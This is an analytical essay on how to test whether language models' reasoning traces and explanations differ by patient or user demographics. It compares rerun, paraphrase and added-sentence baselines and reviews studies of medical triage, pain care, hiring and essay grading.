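An example in *Beyond Accuracy* shows how a similarity score can mislead if no one reads the explanations. The question asks for the statistical term that describes a drug study's results. It involves no patient, but the test still put "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of it. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, gave the correct answer, effect modification, in all seven versions, and the automatic judge found no stereotypes. The printed excerpts all explain effect modification and differ mainly in how they set out the explanation. Yet the explanations had an Explanation Demographic Dissonance of 0.22, above the model's average of 0.17, so someone looking only at the score would conclude that the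 model's reasoning was more sensitive to demographics on this question than on a typical case.

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) avoided the problem by using three human graders instead of a similarity score. The graders compared the answers to a reference scenario with the answers to an altered version of it. Overall, they rated 37% of the pairs "identical or similar" and 51% "different content, similar syntax or structure". An embedding would probably rate the second kind too highly, because the answers share so much of their form. Human grading is also noisy. One grader called 44% of the pairs identical or similar and another called 27%, so this method needs a clear definition of "the same" and more than one grader.

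Checking a similarity score against readers' judgments takes each reader little time. Each volunteer in the study by Sun and colleagues spent less than half an hour on the English–Chinese pairs or less than 90 minutes on the English–Spanish pairs. A medical version would need clinicians, who are harder to recruit, and pairs from the whole range of scores.

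## How much do traces differ when nothing demographic has changed?

MedEqualQA reported an average similarity of about 0.85 between traces for different pronouns, but it had no figure for reruns or rewordings of the same prompt. Some invented numbers show how much that leaves open. Suppose three models all score 0.85 when the shipyard worker changes from "he" to "she":

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
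|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Cough" changed to "persistent cough" | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| "He" changed to "she" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Model A's traces differ almost as much when the same prompt is rerun, so its score of 0.85 is ordinary variation. Model B's similarity score is 0.95 between reruns and barely changes after a different small edit, but it falls to 0.85 when the pronoun changes, so the pronoun does seem to matter for Model B. Model C looks just as affected when compared only with reruns, but the "persistent cough" edit lowers its similarity by the same amount, so its traces change with small edits in wording, whatever they are about.

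### How much reruns vary

Rerunning an unchanged prompt often changes a model's reasoning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each question and counted the distinct lines of reasoning. On two sets of school math problems, most models used about four to six on a typical question. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, models often reached the same answer from different facts, such as geographic facts in one run and historical facts in another.

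Setting the temperature to zero hides this variety but doesn't remove it. On the math problems, the single trace a model produced at temperature zero often followed a line of reasoning that was no more common among the samples than other correct ones, and sometimes less common. A small change in a model's probabilities can therefore produce a very different temperature-zero trace. If an edit lowers a model's chance of opening with the shipyard from 51% to 49%, the traces before and after the edit could rely on entirely different facts.

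Other tests find much more consistent text. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) covers 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, each asked with five styles of step-by-step instruction. For every style, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was between 0.955 and 0.972. The researchers removed common words and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so these figures are not comparable with raw cosines. GPT-5 was significantly more consistent when told to reason by differential diagnosis, intuition or Bayesian updating than with the traditional step-by-step instruction. A rerun baseline therefore has to use the same model, prompt and encoder as the demographic comparison.

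### Rerun, reword or add a sentence

Yang and colleagues compare demographic edits with three controls that leave demographics unchanged. Rerunning the same prompt measures randomness alone. Paraphrasing it measures sensitivity to wording. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment", measures sensitivity to any extra text.

Each paraphrase is meant to change the same share of tokens as the demographic edit it is matched with. One vignette is from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target share. It succeeded for 196 of the 200 gender edits.

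Matching the size of the edits matters because models react more to bigger rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases when a paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it changed 60%. Comparing a pronoun swap with a full rewrite would therefore make almost any pronoun effect look small, while using a one-word paraphrase as the baseline would make almost any rewrite look harmful.

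The type of edit also affects how often the final answer changes. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared paraphrases and synonym swaps with changes of presentation (reordered sentences, new formatting and an added irrelevant sentence), matching the two groups by how much of the text changed. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method, paraphrases and synonym swaps changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often.

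They also compared reasoning traces from 1,800 runs of one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first step was about equally similar to the original's whether the prompt's wording or its presentation changed. From the second step onward, paraphrases and synonyms lowered the similarity by 0.056 to 0.105 more than presentation changes did. Researchers who used an added sentence as their only baseline could therefore mistake ordinary sensitivity to wording for an effect of the pronoun.

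The size of this gap is uncertain. It was 11 points when Zhang and Guo left out the Qwen models. A small Qwen model had written the paraphrases, and some of them may have changed the question. A second judge model rechecked a sample of the decisions and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The gap appeared in 20 of 36 combinations.

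Even a well-matched paraphrase may change the output more than most other rewordings would. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) reports that ordinary statistical tests often find a significant change after a rewording that preserves the meaning. It proposes sampling many equivalent versions of the question and testing whether responses to the edited prompt fall outside the range those versions produce.

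### Medical answers against a baseline

Yang and colleagues began with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped the gender in each and separately paraphrased one sentence. The two models were smaller ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model:

| | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by matched paraphrase | p-value |
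|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The smaller model's flip rate under the gender swap, 14.9%, differs from its rate under the paraphrase (middle column) by only seven questions out of 919, which could easily be chance. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would suggest that the model often diagnoses men and women differently. The larger model changed its answers half as often, but the gender swap changed about 13 more answers than the paraphrase did. The larger model also showed a gap in Jensen-Shannon divergence, which uses the answer probabilities (p = 0.016). The abstract mentions only the smaller model, so it leaves out the one sign of a gender effect in this experiment.

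The second experiment reused MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient vignettes whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage at home, whether to visit a clinic and whether to use resources such as lab tests. Two of the four edits changed gender, by swapping it or removing every sign of it. The other two changed style, by adding uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") or colorful language (exclamations, "really").

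With five metrics, there were 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004 to limit false positives across so many tests. Five results were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question in either model.

The results depended on the baseline. When the baseline was the irrelevant sentence, both style edits appeared to have large effects, but they typically changed more than half the tokens in a vignette, far more than the sentence did. The gender edits still showed no effect.

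Reruns were the most permissive baseline. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than resampling did. It did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Two of the 14 were gender swaps on the larger model, so a study with only a rerun baseline would have reported that this model treats men and women differently. When the edits were compared with paraphrases instead, 12 of the 14 effects disappeared, including both gender swaps. Part of the drop may come from a difference in method, because the rerun test used ten sampled answers per prompt, whereas the paraphrase tests used exact probabilities for two of the metrics and a majority vote of three answers for the other three. Yang and colleagues do not try to separate the effect of the method from that of the baseline.

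### Can the test detect a real effect?

An overly strict test can miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues tried theirs on cases where they knew what to expect. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer for 87% of patients and the larger one for 96%, far more than with paraphrases. As a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. In the smaller model, four of the five metrics showed no effect, and the fifth barely crossed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046). With five metrics tested, one such result could easily be chance.

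These controls show that the test works at the extremes. A real gender effect on treatment advice would probably be much smaller than the effect on answers to "Is this patient male?" Suppose paraphrases change 6 of 100 answers and a gender swap changes 10. If the two sets of changes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the test would usually miss a four-point gap at the strict threshold.

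Yang and colleagues also caution that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, since a small change can make a symptom sound more serious or a patient less reliable. Paraphrases that alter the meaning will change some answers for good reason, so a demographic edit needs a larger effect to stand out from them. The researchers therefore advise reading a null result as "indistinguishable from the paraphrases", not as proof that gender has no effect.

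Comparing only the sizes of changes can also miss a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, using 70 scenarios. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. No demographic change in this experiment had a larger measured effect than the paraphrases. But the metrics ignore direction, so paraphrases that moved the answers just as far, up in some scenarios and down in others, would look equally large. The gender effect in the biography experiment was clearest when direction was measured.

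### Baselines for whole texts

All of those results concern answers, but *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared longer replies. It asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as housing costs, abortion access and the US trade deficit, on behalf of 100 synthetic Americans. Each persona had 22 fields, including age, sex, education and occupation. The models' average cosine similarity between replies to different personas ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4, with a mean of 0.86.

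As a control, each model answered one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times for the same persona. In 20 of the 25 models, replies to different personas were less similar than repeated replies to one persona. The people, agencies and organizations named in the replies varied more across personas in only 14 models. If personas made no difference and each model had an even chance of varying more across personas, 14 or more models would do so about one time in three, and 20 or more about one time in 500.

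Banyas and colleagues were right to include a control, but they ran it on only one topic and one persona. Similarity varied a lot by topic, from 0.82 for housing costs to 0.92 for the trade deficit. Genetically modified food, the control topic, scored 0.87 across personas, above the average. If they compared the 15-topic average with this one topic, some models would appear to tailor their replies only because the control question was easier to answer consistently. Running the control on every topic would rule this out.

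The embedding result may also reflect changes in style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler replies about border security, comparing border documents to a library card, but the facts were not necessarily different. A persona with 22 fields also changes the prompt far more than swapping a pronoun does. *ConsistencyAI* measures factual replies, not reasoning traces, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model justifies the same conclusion differently.

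Sun and colleagues applied a baseline to reasoning traces, but they changed the language of the questions rather than a demographic detail. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased English questions with as little shared wording as possible, and GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered both versions at temperature zero. For 337 questions, all answered correctly, the researchers compared the similarity between the two English traces with the similarity between the original English trace and the traces in the six other languages.

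Changing the language altered the traces more than rewording the question did. The two English traces were more similar step by step than the traces in different languages, by 0.090 on average, and this held for 272 of the 337 questions. The gap varied from 0.041 to 0.136 across the six combinations of model and benchmark. Rescaling the scores separately for each language pair may have favored the English pairs, but by no more than 0.024.

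The baseline itself was far from perfect agreement:

| Average across the six combinations | Two English traces | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level similarity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Whole-text similarity | 0.92 | 0.81 |

About four-fifths of the gap between 0.54 and 1 remains when both traces are in English, so most of it can't be attributed to language. Some of the gap comes from the score itself, since even a direct translation reached only 0.83 in the researchers' example. But rewording a question clearly changes the reasoning steps, even when the answer stays correct and randomness is turned off.

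The gap between the whole-text figure of 0.92 for reworded English questions and MedEqualQA's 0.85 does not establish that pronouns matter. The two numbers come from different models and questions and possibly different encoders, and most MedEqualQA prompts lacked a clinical phrase. The paraphrases were also as heavy as the paraphrasing model could make them, so they are a poor match for a pronoun change. The paraphrase study used only one paraphrase per question and no reruns, so it cannot separate the effect of wording from chance.

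### Different edits for the same group

Even with a baseline, researchers must choose which demographic edit to test. A prompt can indicate that a user is Black by saying so, giving a name, using a dialect or including earlier conversations. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues are interchangeable. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, and measured how each cue changed the answers compared with a prompt that had no cue.

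The shifts depended more on the type of cue than on the group. Shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the cue type was the same, while shifts for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different cue types.

Conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed a gap favoring Black users and another showed a gap favoring white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues also gave opposite results for gender in eight of the nine combinations. A study using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

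Models do not always pick up on a demographic cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement but only 9% to 36% from a name, depending on the list of names. Cues also bring other changes with them. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in OLMo2 than in the other two models. The unfamiliar wording may have influenced the answer without any inference about race.

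Changing "he" to "she" alters little else in the prompt, but it still needs its own matched paraphrase, as does every other cue. A trace study that found no effect of pronouns would not show that names or an explicit "female" have none. Tonneau and colleagues restricted the models to "yes", "no" or a number, so it is unknown whether reasoning traces depend on the cue as much as the answers do.

The format of the question can also matter. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) followed up on this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sending five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage and changing only the applicant's name. They did not find the same reversal, and none of the 36 demographic comparisons was statistically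 significant after correction for multiple tests. In the ranking tasks, applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

Two of the researchers' checks would help a trace study. In one, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see how small an effect they could recover. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. In the other, rewording the instructions seemed to bias models sharply against Black applicants, until the researchers noticed that the two groups had received different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell from −0.32 to −0.01.

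### A paired test for reasoning traces

Comparing each vignette only with other versions of itself avoids that mistake. Yang and colleagues test answers this way, but their method needs two changes to work for traces. A trace study has to use a similarity score, because their probability metrics do not suit open-ended text. It also has to sample several traces per prompt, because traces vary too much for one to represent the prompt.

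For each vignette, the researcher writes a demographic edit and a paraphrase matched to it in size, then collects, say, ten traces for the original and ten for each of the two versions. If s is the similarity between two traces, the distances for vignette i are:

E(i) = average of 1 − s over all pairs of an original trace and an edited trace

P(i) = average of 1 − s over all pairs of an original trace and a paraphrase trace

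Δ(i) = E(i) − P(i)

The test is whether Δ is above zero on average over N vignettes:

t = mean(Δ) / (SD(Δ) / √N)

SD is the standard deviation, and a large positive t means that the demographic edit moved the traces further than the paraphrase did. Here are five invented vignettes:

| Vignette | Distance after pronoun edit | Distance after paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
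| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The mean difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.019, so t is about 2.4 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04. If the researcher compared the two middle columns as separate groups, t would be about 1.1 and the p-value about 0.16. Pairing gives a smaller p-value because it removes the large variation between vignettes.

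Five vignettes are too few for a real study. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting an average difference of 0.01 80% of the time would take about 155 vignettes, or 4,650 responses. MedEqualQA had 69,000 prompts. Comparing the ten original traces with one another provides the rerun baseline without generating more responses.

To study different reasoning behind the same answer, the researcher should compare only traces that share a final answer, for paraphrases as well as demographic edits. Otherwise, changed answers would inflate the distances between traces. The researcher should also report how often answers change, since an edit that changes many answers leaves fewer pairs to compare.

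To test a single vignette, a researcher can use a permutation test, which *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes for any two prompts. The test pools the "he" and "she" traces, shuffles them into two new groups thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. It compares the edit with randomness alone, so it has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' rerun baseline. The paper also warns that a null result means only that the chosen similarity score detected no shift.

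That warning matters for traces because whole-text cosine similarity can miss an omitted step. As a positive control, the researcher could delete the shipyard from the vignette and check that the score changes when the asbestos argument disappears. If it doesn't, a null result for pronouns is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same.

To find out who got the worse reasoning, a researcher needs more than a significant result. The researcher has to count something specific, such as the share of traces that mention the patient's exposure at work, and give the change a sign. Following Yang and colleagues' coding for the biographies, edits from "he" to "she" count as +1 and edits from "she" to "he" as −1. Suppose the shipyard appears in nine of ten "he" traces but only three of ten after the change to "she", a change of −0.6. In another vignette, the patient is originally a woman, and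 changing "she" to "he" raises mentions of the exposure from four in ten to eight in ten. That change is +0.4, which becomes −0.4 when multiplied by −1. The average is −0.5, so the traces mention women's exposures less often. If editing a prompt in either direction made the model mention exposures less, the two signs would cancel and the average would be near zero.

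## What do other studies find when race, sex or ethnicity is changed?

Most studies that change race, sex or ethnicity in medical cases, résumés or student essays measure only whether the answer changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi also analyzed the explanations. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions, each in its original version and in six others that began with a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The six covered White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The models had to write their reasoning before their answer. This produced 5,400 comparisons with the original version.

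The answer changed in 1,097 of these comparisons (20.3%). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, flagged 3,128 of the new explanations (58%) for unsupported assumptions about the patient's group.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported answer change | Explanation drift | Explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% | 0.169 | 61% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% | 0.170 | 66% |
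| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% | 0.181 | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% | 0.244 | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% | 0.193 | 85% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% | 0.462 | 46% |

Explanation drift, measured by the Explanation Demographic Dissonance score, has little relation to how often the judge flagged a model. The explanations from OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, drifted almost twice as much as any other model's, yet the judge flagged it less often than four of the other five. OpenBioLLM was the least accurate, and a model that is often guessing will probably give a different explanation on every run, whoever the patient is. The score also covers all seven explanations, even when they support different answers, so it does not measure how much the reasoning varied behind an unchanged answer.

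### Flagged explanations behind unchanged answers

The paper does not report how many flagged explanations came with an unchanged answer, but its totals set a minimum. The judge could flag each comparison only once, so at most 1,097 flags can belong to comparisons in which the answer changed. At least 2,031 flags must therefore belong to comparisons in which it stayed the same, which is 47% of the 4,303 unchanged answers. If flags were equally common whether or not the answer changed, the number would be about 2,490.

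This suggests that the model's explanation still contained a stereotype in about half the cases where race and sex had no visible effect on the answer, though there are several reasons to be cautious about that reading.

The count of changed answers is uncertain. The six models' reported change rates average 36%, not 20.3%. If they are shares of comparisons, 1,944 answers changed and the minimum falls to 1,184. But each rate is a whole number of 150ths, so they are more likely to be shares of questions on which at least one prefix changed the answer. That would be 324 of 900 sets of questions, with an average of 3.4 changes in each affected set, which fits the 1,097 total. This reading doesn't fit the paper's statement that one prefix changed more than 80% of OpenBioLLM's answers, because one prefix can't change the answers to more questions than all six together.

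MedGemma's result holds under either reading. At most 144 of its 900 answers changed, and the judge flagged about 552 of its explanations, so at least 408 flagged explanations (45% of all its comparisons) came with an unchanged answer.

The flags are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. GPT-4o mini was one of the six models under test, so it judged its own explanations, and no clinician checked any of its verdicts. It put 62% of the flags in a category called "Other" and rated only 24 of them as clinically dangerous. It flagged 85% of one model's explanations, which could mean that the model is very biased or that the judge flags too readily. The paper reports no test of how often it raises a false alarm, such as giving it pairs of explanations for the same unprefixed case.

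One of its verdicts is doubtful. The software that added the prefixes was supposed to use the patient's age if the question gave one, and 45 otherwise. In one case it put "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of a question about a 25-year-old woman who has double vision when she looks sideways. Without a prefix, MedGemma identified a disorder of eye movement and noted that the patient was a young adult. With this prefix, it favored a tumor pressing on the brainstem instead. The judge attributed the change to a stereotype about white men, but the prefix had also made the patient 20 years older, and age is a legitimate reason to reconsider a diagnosis.

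That case has two flags, and the answer changed both times. The only other demographic case that the paper prints in detail has no flags. So the paper contains no example of a stereotyped explanation given with an unchanged answer, which is what the 2,031 are supposed to be.

The researchers also don't report how often a model's answers changed without a prefix. Some would have, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers ran each original question ten times, so they could have calculated this rate. They do report that 47 of 68 classified changes in MedGemma's answers were toward more aggressive care. But those changes are relative to a case with no prefix, so adding any description of a patient could have caused them, and they don't show that one group received more aggressive care than another.

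### Pain treatment, with and without reasoning

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an earlier test in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of reruns. The 20.3% from the prefix study falls within that range. Their own audit, which included a rerun baseline, found almost no effect of identity.

Young and Matthews chose pain because it is well documented that doctors in the United States give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients. The audit covered 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran in more than one configuration, such as with reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The patients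 were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, and the prompt either stated this or implied it with a name. Young and Matthews compared the models' answers for each patient with their answers for a White man with the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected only within one model and setting, and in all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, typically by half a percentage point and never by more than 4.2 points.

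The results for opioids are less conclusive. In the part of the audit that used only six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

They also show that a single name can create an apparent bias. When names were the only cue, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The model rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A study with one name per group could have reported a bias against White men if it had used "Greg Baker".

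Turning reasoning on changed treatment for all patients much more than it changed the differences between them. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain about 0.4 points higher and offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B showed a similar pattern when reasoning effort went from low to high, and it recommended the higher dose 16 to 19 percentage points less often. On the six-case set, however, Qwen3.6 35B rated pain about 0.4 points lower with reasoning on.

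Only one difference between groups changed significantly when reasoning was turned on. When names were the cue, DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men fell by 0.21 points relative to those for White men. Ratings for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women also fell relative to those for White men, by 0.15 to 0.16 points. All these comparisons use the same White men as the reference, so the most likely cause is a change in the ratings for White men.

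Every response also included a one-sentence rationale, which Young and Matthews stored but did not analyse. They published the saved responses, so another researcher could compare the rationales for a Black woman and a White man who received the same pain rating and drug, using the reruns as a baseline. But one sentence leaves little room for differences, and the prompt asked for it after the ratings. Young and Matthews note that such a short format may hide a bias that would appear in free text.

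Reasoning had a worse effect in emergency triage. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit, the same two researchers asked five models to rate how urgently patients needed care on a five-level scale. They swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 cases built from real hospital records. The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made these changes more common in four of the five models and made all five agree less with the human ratings.

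Random variation cannot explain Gemini 3 Flash's changes. It changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, but in only 0.5% when the researchers removed the name, age and gender, which left the two prompts in a pair nearly or completely identical. When DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings for a pair differed, the woman received the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. As in the biography experiment, a consistent direction is stronger evidence of bias than a flip rate. The paper's abstract and main results cover the ratings, not what the models wrote before giving them.

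The two audits don't necessarily conflict. They used different models and asked for different decisions, and the triage audit had far more cases, which made a small effect easier to detect.

### Reasoning about invented patients

A reasoning model may bring in race or sex even when nobody mentions either. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 medical conditions, then compared the patients' race and sex with US statistics.

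For the typical condition, both models overrepresented Black patients in their cases, o3-mini by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. An earlier study had found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make the problem worse, but they took the GPT-4 figure from that study instead of testing GPT-4 alongside the new models. Other differences between the models or tests could therefore explain the larger excess.

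They also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for 20 of the 18,000 patients it had invented. The reason given for the choice of patient was that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, with no figures. Such an association can be true and still distort the set of patients. If a disease is somewhat more common in Black people, a model that treats this as a reason to make the patient Black will do so nearly every time.

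The same association could affect a diagnosis, for example by moving a disease up the list when the patient is Black, but Docking and colleagues did not test that. Their models chose the patient's identity, so the study could not compare reasoning between paired prompts that led to the same answer. The 20 traces show that DeepSeek-R1 can reason from demographic generalizations, but they don't show how often it does so when a doctor provides the patient's details.

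### Hiring and grading with written reasons

Outside medicine, some researchers have tested whether asking a model to justify its decisions makes them fairer. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, did this for hiring in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés and added details that suggest ethnicity and gender, such as speaking Tamil, volunteering at a mosque or building custom PCs, without changing the job qualifications. Eighteen models then either chose between each of these résumés and a plain version or scored every résumé from 1 to 100.

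Résumés that suggested a Chinese man ranked highest on average, and those that suggested an Indian or Malay candidate tended to rank lowest. The researchers then repeated the test, asking for two or three sentences of explanation before each decision. With explanations, the gap in win rates between the most and least favored groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the head-to-head comparisons, and the equivalent gap in the scoring test rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant.

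These results suggest that a short explanation does not reliably reduce bias, but they are too weak to show that it increases bias. Tan and colleagues compared decisions made with and without explanations but did not compare the explanations with each other, so two candidates who received the same score for different reasons would count as treated equally.

In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) tested language models as graders. They gave the models identical solutions to math problems, coding problems and essay assignments, changing only the supposed author's name and race or gender. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

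GPT-4o changed its grade on 17% of the math solutions when the author's race changed and on 13% when the gender changed. It also changed 9% of the grades when the author's details were meaningless placeholders such as "XXXXX", so roughly half or more of the apparent effect may be ordinary instability. Gemini 1.5 Pro's essay grades changed more often with placeholders (13.3%) than with race (10%). Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 30 essays, which would make this a difference of one essay.

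Asking the graders for written reasons made almost no difference to their consistency, and some of the reasons made no sense. In one example, a student solves 19 − 3 = 2 + r and gets r = 14, which is correct. When the student was named "Emily", the model gave full marks and explained why each step was right. When the student was named "Ebony", it marked the same solution wrong, but gave r = 14 as the correct answer in its explanation.

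Zhou and Di Eugenio also gave models a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which racial group each author belonged to. In this test, written reasons generally reduced the bias, but not in Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one case, the model wrote that assigning answers to racial groups was inappropriate, but then assigned the incorrect solution to a Black student and the correct one to an Asian student.

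Each of these examples involves a biased or inconsistent decision that anyone could find without reading the explanation. Unequal treatment is harder to find when a grader gives Emily and Ebony the same mark but writes them different comments.

### Different comments on the same essay

Two studies of essay feedback come close to that case, although neither asked for a grade. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on 600 essays by eighth graders. They added a sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White", and compared the models' wording. Students labeled by race, first language or disability tended to get more praise and less substantive criticism for the same essay.

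The prompt may have encouraged this. It asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then mentioned the student's race, which could imply that race was relevant to those needs. When the researchers used names instead of labels, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The results also depended on the assignment. For labels such as race and sex, only 24% to 38% of the most distinctive words were the same for an essay about community service and one about a rock formation on Mars, compared with 63% to 72% for labels about learning needs and motivation.

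*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) compared feedback on essays using embeddings instead of word counts. Six models were told that an essay was by John at an all-boys school or by Emily at an all-girls school. The feedback differed significantly for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1. As a baseline, the study also repeated the prompts for 300 essays. This produced at most tiny shifts, so chance probably does not explain the differences in the first three models.

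The differences may still be partly superficial. The average cosine distance rose by only 0.007 for GPT-5 mini and 0.030 for Llama 3 8B, and feedback that calls a student "Emily" instead of "John" will have a slightly different embedding even if the advice is identical. But the researchers also read some of the feedback and found more suggestions that left the choice to the student when the cue was male, and more commands when it was female. That would be a difference in treatment, even if both essays got the same grade.

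### Which studies compared explanations for the same answer

Only one of these studies compared texts in pairs that were certain to share an answer:

| Study | Task | Text that the models wrote | Compared the text in pairs with the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Medical questions | Reasoning traces | Not separately; pairs with changed answers are mixed in |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Medical questions | Explanations | Not separately; same problem |
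| Young and Matthews | Pain treatment | One-sentence rationales | No; they did not analyze the rationales |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | Emergency triage | Step-by-step reasoning in one condition | No; the main results compare urgency ratings |
| Docking and colleagues | Inventing patients | Reasoning traces, 20 of which they read | No; there was no shared answer |
| Tan and colleagues | Hiring | Short rationales | No; they compared decisions |
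| Zhou and Di Eugenio | Grading | Rationales | No; they compared grades |
| Tan, Phalen and Demszky | Essay feedback | Feedback | No; there was no grade |
| Du and colleagues | Essay feedback | Feedback | No; there was no grade |
| *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* | Hiring, triage, credit and legal decisions | Justifications | Yes; the prompt fixed the decision |

The one "yes" needs a qualification, because the models were explaining decisions they had not made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda told five models what had been decided about a person, for example that an employer had rejected an application, and asked them to explain the decision. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the person's demographic details, usually a name. The 80 scenarios and five models made 400 pairs, and the decision was the same within each pair because the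 prompts stated it.

The paper reports significant differences on all eight of its measures, which include length, tone, reading level and how often the model hedges. But its test checked whether the typical size of the differences was above zero, ignoring which person had the higher score. Sizes cannot be negative, so almost any variation between two texts would pass. The models ran at temperature zero, and the study did not include a paraphrase to show how much an unrelated change to the prompt would matter.

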